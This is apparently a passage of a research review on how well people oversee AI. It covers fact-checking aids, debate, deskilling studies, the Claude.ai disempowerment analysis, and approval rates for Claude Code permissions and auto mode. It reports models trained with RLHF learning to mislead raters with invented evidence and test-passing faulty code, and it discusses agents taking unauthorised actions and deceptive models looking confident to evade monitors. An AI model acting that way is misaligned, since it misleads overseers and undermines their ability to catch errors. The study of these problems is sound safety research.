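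OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from 2024, was trained to write critiques of computer code. It found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who used it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. Yet, as Jain and colleagues point out, the combination of person and model didn't outperform the model.

Wen and colleagues studied unaided raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people to check the answers within a few minutes. The models had become no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. The models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs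 that passed the simple tests a rater would try. Unaided raters can therefore become less accurate as training continues, which gives developers a reason to add aids even where unaided ratings look good today.

### Help with checking facts

Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help with a task raters already do, judging whether an AI-written sentence is accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

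The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search engine, so it came from the same family of models as the writer. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on each claim, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on this verdict, and this tracked its accuracy fairly well.

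The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 ordinary online workers who rated them without help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when a majority vote decided each sentence. Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide wherever its confidence was above 62% and left the other 280 sentences to people's majority vote. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the vote there added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

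The AI was now worse than the people it might assist, but it could still have found something useful to them. Jain and colleagues ran ten parallel experiments with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. Three of the groups show the main result for the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Correlation of their errors with the AI's |
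|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.10 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 0.17 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.44 |

The paper gives most of these percentages. The 45% follows from the other two in its row, and the correlations follow from the percentages. The correlations are the r in the formula for joint misses, and the one in the last row is close to the 0.49 in the dermatology experiment.

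Quoted evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Wrong verdicts made people significantly less accurate when they came with reasoning or a confidence score. Wrong verdicts shown alone reduced accuracy less, and the drop was not statistically significant. Raters in every assisted group had read warnings that the AI could mislead them. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered to double people's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but the offer didn't reduce over-reliance either.

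Showing raters the evidence may work well because the evidence can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the checker finds a page that dates a bridge to 1932 but marks the sentence "The bridge opened in the 1920s" as accurate. Raters who see only the page have a good chance of noticing the error, but they may not compare the dates if they also see a tick and a fluent explanation.

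But the AI still chose which pages to quote. In the dermatology experiment, physicians mostly gave up right answers when a source seemed to support the tool's wrong one. The fact-checker had no incentive to hide evidence, so the experiment can't show that quoted evidence would still be safe to rely on if the model choosing it were trying to get a bad answer approved.

Next, 264 people rated the sentences with evidence, enough for majority votes. Their majority verdicts on the 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this experiment, and practice helped a lot. When members of the same pool later rated all 1,918 sentences without help, individual accuracy was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Their combined accuracy with the AI was 90.3% when they rated without help and 90.5% when they had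 evidence. Some of the earlier gain from evidence therefore probably came from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

The full output with a confidence score lowered these practised raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. About 470 people took part in each of these later experiments, so this is one of the better-supported results.

Routing by confidence also means that people don't review the mistakes the AI is confident about, and the headline accuracy doesn't show how many there are. The checker made about 236 mistakes, of which only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people saw. The other 125 or so were in sentences the AI was confident about.

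### Whether people can beat simple deference

Recchia and colleagues gave people the harder job of judging a model with much more knowledge than they had. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

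Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. They had tips from Bowman's participants on how to interrogate it and spent about seven minutes on each question, but simply asking for its answer and copying it would have scored slightly higher, at 75%.

Each of the 192 participants had one case in which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the model simply argued for the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant made a lucky mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the 192 cases, questioning the model exposed a contradiction or produced information that led to the right answer. Questioning would be less useful against a model that told a consistent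 false story.

Before the conversation, half of the participants had also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others). However, they moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, reading arguments for both sides helps people when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer's judgment matters most. The participants who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because the others more readily trusted a model that was usually right.

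The second study gave people more time and outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its claims. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to be useful, so the study tested rather poor guidance.

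Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This included people who earned a $15 bonus for each correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people counted support for any of the argument's claims as support for its conclusion. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in whether a verb meant "cry" or "scream". Someone who looked up the word for "funeral" and found that GPT-4 had explained it correctly would have learned nothing about which option was right, but might well have trusted GPT-4 more.

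Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people can't establish much, but this is the pattern to expect if seeing an AI's answer moves people's accuracy towards the AI's, helping weak judges and hindering strong ones. The mammography software seems to have had this effect.

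Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who asked once or not at all. The same was true in a repeat of the experiment. This suggests that some of the original success came from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

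That rule can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating an argument. If a person knows 30 of 100 answers for certain, and a model gets 70% of any set of questions right, together they get 30 plus 70% of the other 70, which is 79. But the gain comes from questions that the person can answer and the model can't, so it disappears once the model also gets those 30 right. The reanalysis weakens the results less for questions about long passages, where people may have contributed a different skill.

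### A wider range of tasks

The fact-checking result came from one kind of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains on 1,886 questions covering tasks such as reading comprehension, graduate-level science, web research and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. Rishub Jain directed this project too. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model, and 420 people answered questions without the researchers' assistance.

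On the 952 questions used for the main results, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Sending each question to either the AI or the people, based on confidence, raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%.

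This comparison group wasn't strictly unaided, because the instructions let people search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI. Some of the overlap between their mistakes and GPT-5-mini's may therefore come from their own use of AI.

Xu and colleagues tried two aids on questions where the AI was unsure. The first showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mostly from the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

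Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and people did adopt a wrong suggestion 61% of the time. But the fact-checking study's stricter definition requires that people do worse with the aid than without it, and they didn't. The aid helped them recognise right answers but didn't help them much to catch wrong ones, and the correlation between their errors and the AI's rose from about 0.26 to 0.36.

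The second aid split each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered the parts it was confident about, 59 people answered the rest, and GPT-5-mini combined the answers into a final one. This version of task decomposition avoided the asymmetry only because it helped in neither case. Accuracy changed by −7.7 points where the AI had been right and +1.2 where it had been wrong, and neither change was significant. The correlation with the AI's errors fell to about 0.17, so the final answers were more independent of the AI's.

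The averages combine very different results across tasks. Splitting questions up helped with web research and reading comprehension, but none of the final answers was right on the 17 deception questions, which asked people to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote subquestions about the gardening advice, so nobody considered the assistant's behaviour. Recursive reward modelling depends on the helpers' tasks covering everything that matters, but here the model wrote the tasks and didn't include checking for deception.

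People seemed to have the most to offer in detecting deception. In one set of conversations, their majority verdict was right on 83% and the AI's on 82%, but they tended to fail on different cases. People noticed an assistant that steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Combining their verdicts well would require some way to tell which to trust in each case. The AI's confidence didn't help with this on the deception tasks, because it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

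### People and AI models as judges of debates

Debate is meant to help a judge who can't just trust one adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for an experiment with five conditions. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, for example that a 2021 mission had taken an all-civilian crew to space or that it had been cancelled. In the main condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again.

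In that condition, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards (p = 0.028). In another condition, people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right statement half the time. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is promising. The debate seems to have changed minds in the right direction, but the judges' final accuracy isn't clearly better than chance. The group started below the 50% that guessing would give, and 92 coin flips would produce at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The single adviser was also a weak comparison, since always following it would have given 50% accuracy. Recchia and colleagues argue for comparing oversight methods with an adviser that chooses its own side and is usually right, which is much harder to beat.

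Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate judgments, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. In another condition, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. Confident judgments were also more reliable. Those made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

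The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think the AI judges had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate. People gained more from the debate, but even after improving they were right far less often than Claude Sonnet 4 was after its decline.

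Elasky and colleagues also used AI judges. Where debate helped, these judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If people respond the same way, a human judge might need to read only an answer and one good objection.

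### When the overseer is less accurate than the AI

Whether an overseer improves on the AI depends on two rates. Suppose the AI is right with probability a on questions with two possible answers. The overseer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and overturns a share f of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c − af

so the overseer improves on the AI only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the overseer has to be three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 95% the ratio is 19, and at 99% it is 99.

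The published figures make it possible to work out both rates for two of the experiments:

| Overseers | AI's accuracy | Ratio needed | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers overturned (f) | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, after talking to the model | 75% | 3.0 | 37.5% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Jain and colleagues, hard sentences, no help | 60.5% | 1.5 | 61.5% | 29% | 2.1 |
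| The same sentences, with evidence | 60.5% | 1.5 | 64% | 21% | 3.1 |
| The same sentences, with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 60.5% | 1.5 | 45% | 14% | 3.2 |

The participants who talked to the model were about as good as the unaided fact-checkers at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the fact-checkers improved on the AI, because they saw just the sentences on which it was weak. Evidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But even people who overruled wrong answers 3.1 times as often as right ones would lower the accuracy of any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, if they reviewed all its answers and had the last word.

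The last two rows have almost the same ratio, but the overseers behaved very differently. People who saw the full output rarely overturned a right answer, but they accepted more than half of the wrong ones. People who saw only evidence caught nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. Showing only evidence is slightly better for a company that wants accurate labels on average (73.3% to 69.8%), and much better for catching the AI's mistakes.

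An overseer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if an objection leads to a closer look instead of replacing the AI's answer. A false alarm then takes some time but doesn't make a right answer wrong, and catching one disastrous command may be worth many false alarms. An aid for this kind of work should raise the share of wrong answers that people catch, even if it does little for their overall score. On present evidence, quotations without a verdict come closest to doing this, and arguments for both sides are worth testing further. In the fact-checking study, however, a crude version of such arguments, two opposing write-ups of the same sentence, neither helped nor harmed. It was twice as long as any other aid, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it.

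Reviewing only the cases where the AI is unsure avoids the high ratio, but it depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The fact-checker was unsure about roughly half of its mistakes, and in the deception tasks the AI's doubts were not a useful guide to its errors. A model trying to deceive its overseers would also have good reason to appear confident.

All of these calculations need labels from someone who knows which of the AI's answers are wrong. Jain and colleagues expect these labels to become harder to collect as models become nearly as capable as the experts who supply them, and they doubt that good labels exist even now for some subjects, such as moral reasoning. Without good labels, a developer can measure how often people overrule the AI, but not how often they are right to.

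## Studies of how regular AI use changes skill and judgment

Most people who can tell whether an AI's answers are right learned how by doing the work themselves. If AI now does that work, there may be fewer such people in ten years, and those who remain may be out of practice. The experiments described so far can't show whether this is happening, because most lasted no more than a few hours.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

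The usual argument is that reviewers need expertise to notice mistakes, keep that expertise through practice, and get less practice once a tool does the work. Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft that a computer controlled while a human operator stood by to take over.

Bainbridge explained that experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and have to keep correcting. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, and she gave the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and then ignored. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal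 running.

The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand. The next generation would never have done so, and might be less prepared as a result. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

Bainbridge also described a problem that practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions in detail and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Scalable oversight methods are meant to make it possible, but this is harder if the overseer is losing skill.

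Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma in AI oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who supervise AI agents. But losing a skill doesn't always weaken oversight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still notice when the GPS shows the ship in the middle of a desert.

The argument also combines three claims that each need their own evidence: people make less effort while they have an aid, they do worse without it afterwards, and they become less able to judge the aid itself. Someone who always splits restaurant bills with a calculator makes less effort, but may still be able to do the sum on paper and would probably question a total of £4,000.

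### Effort while the aid is in use

There is fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when AI helps them, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal's experiment did when the AI was confident. The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

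Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative interpretation of that study's results. The evidence for lingering effects is particularly thin. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in the study's final session, and some of them were switching from unaided writing to ChatGPT rather than from ChatGPT to unaided writing.

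The measures are also hard to interpret. Composing an essay and editing a chatbot's draft are different tasks, so brain activity should differ between them even if the chatbot does no lasting harm. People can also be expected to forget sentences they didn't compose. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT users were less engaged with their essays, but weak evidence that they became worse writers.

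Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. The workers often reported less mental effort. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, point out that surveys like this may not capture the effects of AI use. People who trust an AI may, for example, use it for easier tasks.

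Self-reports can show how hard a task felt and whether people think they checked the result, but not what they missed. A lawyer who says reviewing a contract with AI took little effort may have skipped important clauses, or may only have avoided tedious formatting.

Records of behaviour are more informative. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program, recorded over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

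### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The most discussed evidence that professionals do worse without an aid after using it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI tool marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

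The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers could therefore study colonoscopies done without AI by doctors who used it on other days. They compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

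Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies when they had AI to help detect growths.

But other changes that winter could also have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. A comparison with centres that had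 not introduced AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had managed alone a few months earlier. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for lost skill. But if the centres were too busy, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

Much of the drop came from the five women doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average without any particular cause, and Budzyń and colleagues say this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

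*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objection that two other measures did not fall significantly. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, roughly in line with the main result, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so any additional growths the doctors missed were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

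A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The trial's rates are based on patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

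| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Their later unaided rate also appeared higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' characteristics. For experienced doctors, the results are consistent with the rate falling to about 23%, rising slightly, or anything in between. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

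Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since it didn't improve their detection.

Some studies found benefits. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates learned faster. However, doctors might have improved over three years without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*,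 a review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger than evidence that it can make experts lose one, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that was able to write the full solution.

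Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested how well they could find errors, read code and understand the main concepts. Someone supervising AI-written code would need these skills. The group that had the assistant earlier averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The assistant also didn't make people significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without the assistant had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it, and they probably learned from solving them themselves.

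How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
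| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, similar to the average for the group without AI. But the groups are very small. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so retyping didn't seem to help. Bainbridge had noticed something similar when plants made operators fill in a log to keep them alert. People can write down numbers without taking them in.

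The participants seem to have been partly aware of the problem. Those with the assistant rated their learning lower, and some said afterwards that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But the experiment lasted only about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results can't show how much anyone would know after months in a job.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting participants to work without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in another pilot, about a quarter did so despite clear warnings. Researchers studying unaided judgment may increasingly have to watch participants work to make sure they aren't using AI.

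*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments. AI often improves people's work at the time but leaves their later unaided ability unchanged or reduced, depending on how the interaction is designed. People whose ability is unchanged haven't been deskilled. Shen and Tamkin mention a study in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for non-technical consultants, who could do data science with it but not once it was taken away.

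*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. Cheaper help led people to ask more often, and those who asked did worse than those who didn't once the help was gone. They may have asked because they were struggling, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

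Skilled people may gain from practising with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025, using patterns in their practice as signs of AI use. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite competitions. Among people who started in the AI era and reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with better performance without AI. But qualifying for the contest requires skill, so this comparison would mostly exclude people who had let AI replace their practice.

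### Whether regular users can still judge the aid

The most important claim for oversight is that regular users become worse at judging the AI, but it has the least evidence. A direct test would assign some people to use an AI for several months and others to work without it, then show both groups the AI's work with some planted mistakes. None of these studies did that. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors found growths alone, not how well they noticed when the AI had missed one.

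Shen and Tamkin's questions about finding errors come closest to testing the ability to oversee AI. The results suggest that people who learn a subject by handing the work to AI will be worse at checking code in that subject, but they don't show that an experienced programmer loses the ability to check code.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. By the third, they had become much less confident that they could verify AI answers to difficult problems. The paper interprets this as lost skill, but people who have learned how convincing a wrong answer can look may be less confident and also better at checking.

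An overseer can also lose track of a particular system without losing any general skill. Bainbridge wrote that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes how software teams can similarly lose their shared understanding of a system they are responsible for. An excellent engineer who hasn't read the code that AI wrote last month may be unable to judge today's change to it. Reading the code would fix this, and would take less time than rebuilding a lost skill.

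Regular use could also make people better judges of an AI if they get the kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend.

### What people hand over to Claude

People can keep all their skills and still leave more decisions to AI. Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values.

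Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort the person's beliefs by describing the forest as scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressing them to put economic needs above a forest they care about. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that they send even though it doesn't express their real position.

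A transcript rarely reveals what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For values, this meant people leaving moral judgments to Claude, and for actions, leaving it to make personal decisions or write personal messages. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
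| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs that distortion had actually happened were rarer. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgments, but they could have detected one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

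These numbers are rough. Claude itself did the classifying, and although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's, the scale had only four levels. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone came to rely on Claude more over time.

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software development. The low figure for software may understate the risk to professional oversight, because the researchers first filtered out purely technical conversations, and value judgments can look technical. For example, a conversation about how to weight farms in an analysis might never have reached the classifier.

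In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. But they were above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them.

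Training on such ratings could therefore encourage distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Using it to choose among up to 32 answers to each prompt didn't much change how often the replies were disempowering. It didn't increase such replies as much as users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably reduce them either.

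## Observations of people overseeing AI systems at work

Coding agents provide an unusually detailed record of how people oversee AI in ordinary work. Agents such as Claude Code have usually asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, and the companies that make them can count how often users approve or refuse. These users often have AI-aided judgment, since much of what they know about a command comes from the agent that is about to run it.

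### Permission requests

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval, so they do object when deciding what the agent should do.

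To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic paid for a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, an automated check that uses an AI model to decide whether an action can go ahead. The published figures imply these counts:

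| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. The correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's was only about 0.09. The testers added little because they missed most of the dangerous commands, whether or not auto mode caught them.

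They also did worse in longer sessions, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue would explain this, though people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. Developers protecting their own work might catch more than 13.6%, but they would need to catch far more to match the automated check. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is the better option, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

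Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Adding back the explanations and the results of the agent's actions made the classifier worse at spotting unauthorised actions. In this respect, the classifier is more independent of the agent than a user who reads the agent's reasons before clicking "approve". But the classifier Anthropic described was itself a Claude model, so it could share some of the agent's misunderstandings.

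### How oversight changes with experience

Experienced users check fewer of an AI agent's actions in advance but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to 9%.

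Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works if the user notices the mistake in time and can undo it, but it doesn't restore a database the agent has already deleted. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes, including the roughly 17% that happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

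People were less involved in harder work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on simple tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. On complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Relying on the agent to ask misses the mistakes it makes confidently, as does sending people only the answers an AI is unsure about.

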